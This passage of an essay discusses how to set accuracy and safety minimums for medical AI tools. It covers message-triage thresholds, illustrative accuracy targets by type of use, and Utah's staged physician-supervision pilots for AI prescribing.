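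The argument for judging models by patient outcomes is strong for treatment advice but hard to act on. Doctors tend to give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so simple comparisons in health records can make a good drug look harmful. Outcomes are also a poor measure of some tasks, such as drafting notes. A note that leaves out a penicillin allergy is a bad note even if nobody gives that patient penicillin.

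Agents raise a further problem because they carry out a series of steps, such as reading a patient's record, ordering a test and then proposing a diagnosis. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) calls for benchmarks that assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources, as well as the final output. Suppose two agents each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly, but one orders CT scans for 20 patients and the other for all 100. The second agent is no more accurate, but it uses five times as many scans and exposes 80 more people to radiation. A hospital could set a maximum number of scans per correct diagnosis, much as a tuberculosis programme limits laboratory tests per case found.

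### Can a minimum move from one job to another?

Basu and colleagues required a sensitivity and specificity of at least 80% for sorting messages without a physician. They took this minimum from the IDx-DR eye-screening trial. None of the tools or combinations they tested reached it. The best balanced combination had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 57.5%.

The tools fell so far short of the 80% minimum that its exact value hardly affects the verdict. The value would matter for a better tool, because a missed overdose, unlike missed eye disease, may kill someone the same night. A tool that just met the minimum would miss 16 or 17 hazards in every 1,000 messages.

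The eye trial's figure doesn't suit this job, but the method for deriving a minimum does. Suppose clinicians would otherwise read every message. A tool then helps only if the harmless messages it spares them are worth more than the hazards it misses. With the study's prevalence of about 8%, the condition on negative results gives these minimum specificities:

| Harm of one missed hazard, in unnecessary reviews | Specificity needed at 80% sensitivity | Specificity needed at 95% sensitivity |
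|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45% | 11% |
| 50 | 90% | 22% |
| 100 | Impossible | 45% |

The borrowed 80% specificity is therefore too strict in the first row and too lax in the second. In the third row, no tool with 80% sensitivity is good enough.

The weight of 25 comes from the study, whose researchers trained one tool with a penalty 25 times as large for a missed hazard as for a false alarm. That was a training setting, not a considered clinical judgement, but it can be used to check the two workflows that the study recommends. Both keep a clinician in the loop and had to reach a sensitivity of at least 80%, with no minimum for specificity.

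| Per 1,000 messages | Single screening tool | Review if two or more tools flag |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to clinicians | 729 | 878 |
| Hazards missed | 12 | 5 |
| Harmless messages spared | 259 | 117 |
| Harmless messages spared per hazard missed | 22 | 23 |

Both workflows spare fewer than 25 reviews for each hazard they miss, so by the researchers' own weighting, the clinicians would do slightly better to keep reading every message. If they don't have time for that, the screening tool has some value. The 729 messages it selected contained 85.5% of the hazards, while 729 picked at random would contain about 73%. This gain is modest, though the paper describes the result as what "did work".

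### A minimum for each kind of use

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula instead assign minimum accuracies to broad types of use. They call these figures illustrative, say their data do not support any particular value, and leave each institution and its clinicians to set the actual minimums.

| Use | Illustrative minimum accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drafts and summaries that a clinician always reviews | About 60–70% |
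| Finding evidence for a clinician who makes the decision | About 75–85% |
| Recommendations with little or no supervision | Over 90% |

The minimum accuracy can be lower for supervised use because a person who checks the output can catch mistakes. How much lower depends on how many they catch. If 35% of drafts contain an error and the clinician catches nine in ten of those errors, 3.5% of the final notes are wrong. If a tired clinician catches only half, 17.5% are wrong, which is worse than an unsupervised system with 90% accuracy. Anyone who sets a minimum for supervised use should therefore also measure how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

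I also doubt that accuracy on multiple-choice questions is the right measure for any of the three. It counts every wrong answer equally, and a summary has no answer options. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula acknowledge that it is at best a proxy for clinical usefulness.

Their experiments also show that a model's accuracy can depend on how it is used, which makes requirements harder to set. On a collection of 7,663 medical questions, the largest MedGemma scored 59.9% when it answered directly and 80.1% when repeated prompts made it reason at length. The first score is just below the lowest illustrative minimum, while the second is well within the middle range. More reasoning did not always help. When the researchers supplied a text that contained the answer, up to 13.2% of initially correct answers became wrong as the models continued reasoning. A requirement therefore has to apply to the whole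 set-up, including the instructions and any documents the model receives, and a hospital that changes any of these needs to test again.

### Utah's staged supervision

Utah has doctors check everything at first and reduces the checks as evidence accumulates. This approach would work for a language model because it requires no score or cut-off. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health diagnoses acne and issues new prescriptions.

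The system's job is very narrow. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Automatic rules, called hard stops, block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm and when that harm would be harder to undo.

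*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The office's general description of such pilots instead has two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage and requires monthly audits of at least 10% of cases in the last.

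To leave the first stage, the system must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops. Separate requirements make sense for the same reason that the FDA sets separate limits for the two errors of a drug-resistance test. A disagreement over which cream to use matters much less than giving tretinoin to a pregnant patient.

However, the numbers are small for such a decision. If the system agrees with the physicians on 95 of 100 patients, its true rate of agreement could be from 89% to 98%. How much a record of no missed hard stops shows depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If there were 40, the system could still be missing up to 9% of them. Agreement is also more likely when the physician sees the system's proposal first, since a doctor may approve a prescription that they would not have written. A better test would ask physicians to make their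 own decisions for some patients before seeing the proposal.

A single severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure pauses the Utah Office of AI Policy's pilot, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case. A system that misses a benchmark cannot advance, and the office can end a pilot at any time for any reason. The office's account gives no error rate that would stop the pilot, but its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves the safety protocol to an attached schedule, which may contain a numerical limit.

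Stopping after one severe event is a reasonable rule for rare, serious harm, but it would not catch a gradual rise in mild errors, such as prescribing acne cream to people who have a different skin condition. To catch those, the state needs to set a minimum rate of agreement for the later audits and make the audits large enough to detect a fall. If Nolla treated 500 patients a month, a 10% audit would cover 50. Five disagreements among those 50 would be compatible with a true rate of agreement from 78% to 97%.

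An earlier Utah pilot shows why it matters how a regulator counts cases. In it, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter recommending suspension.

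Doctronic's system could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. The amended agreement requires 250 in each group of medications. Under the original rule, a long run of routine prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets could have counted as evidence about every other drug on the list. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

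### What broad tests are still good for

Nobody can write a requirement for every question a person might ask a chatbot at home. A broad test at least samples many of those questions, and may reveal a weakness in a subject no hospital has thought to examine.

Broad tests are also much cheaper to repeat. A developer can rerun a multiple-choice exam on every new version of a model and quickly see whether it has become worse at, say, paediatrics. Feng and colleagues tested general-purpose models from three companies, all of which have since released newer ones. The researchers name the cost of collecting expert ratings again as an obstacle to keeping such results current.

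A poor result on a broad test can rule a model out for some jobs. MedGemma's failure in a specialist exam is a good reason not to let it advise patients unsupervised, although it is little evidence of whether the model can summarise a clinic note. A good result is much weaker evidence that a model is fit for a job. GPT-5.5 found every hazard in the scripted cases with the help of retrieval, but missed about three-quarters of those in real messages.

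The two kinds of test work best in sequence, with the broad test first. Suppose a clinic wants to show that a model finds more than 80% of hazardous messages, and the model's true sensitivity is 90%. By the same calculation as for sore throats, the clinic would need 109 hazardous messages. At the prevalence in the Medicaid study, physicians would have to label about 1,300 messages to find that many. The clinic could use the labelled messages to test several models, but it would learn nothing until physicians had read them all. A broad test takes little work and can show whether any model is worth that effort.
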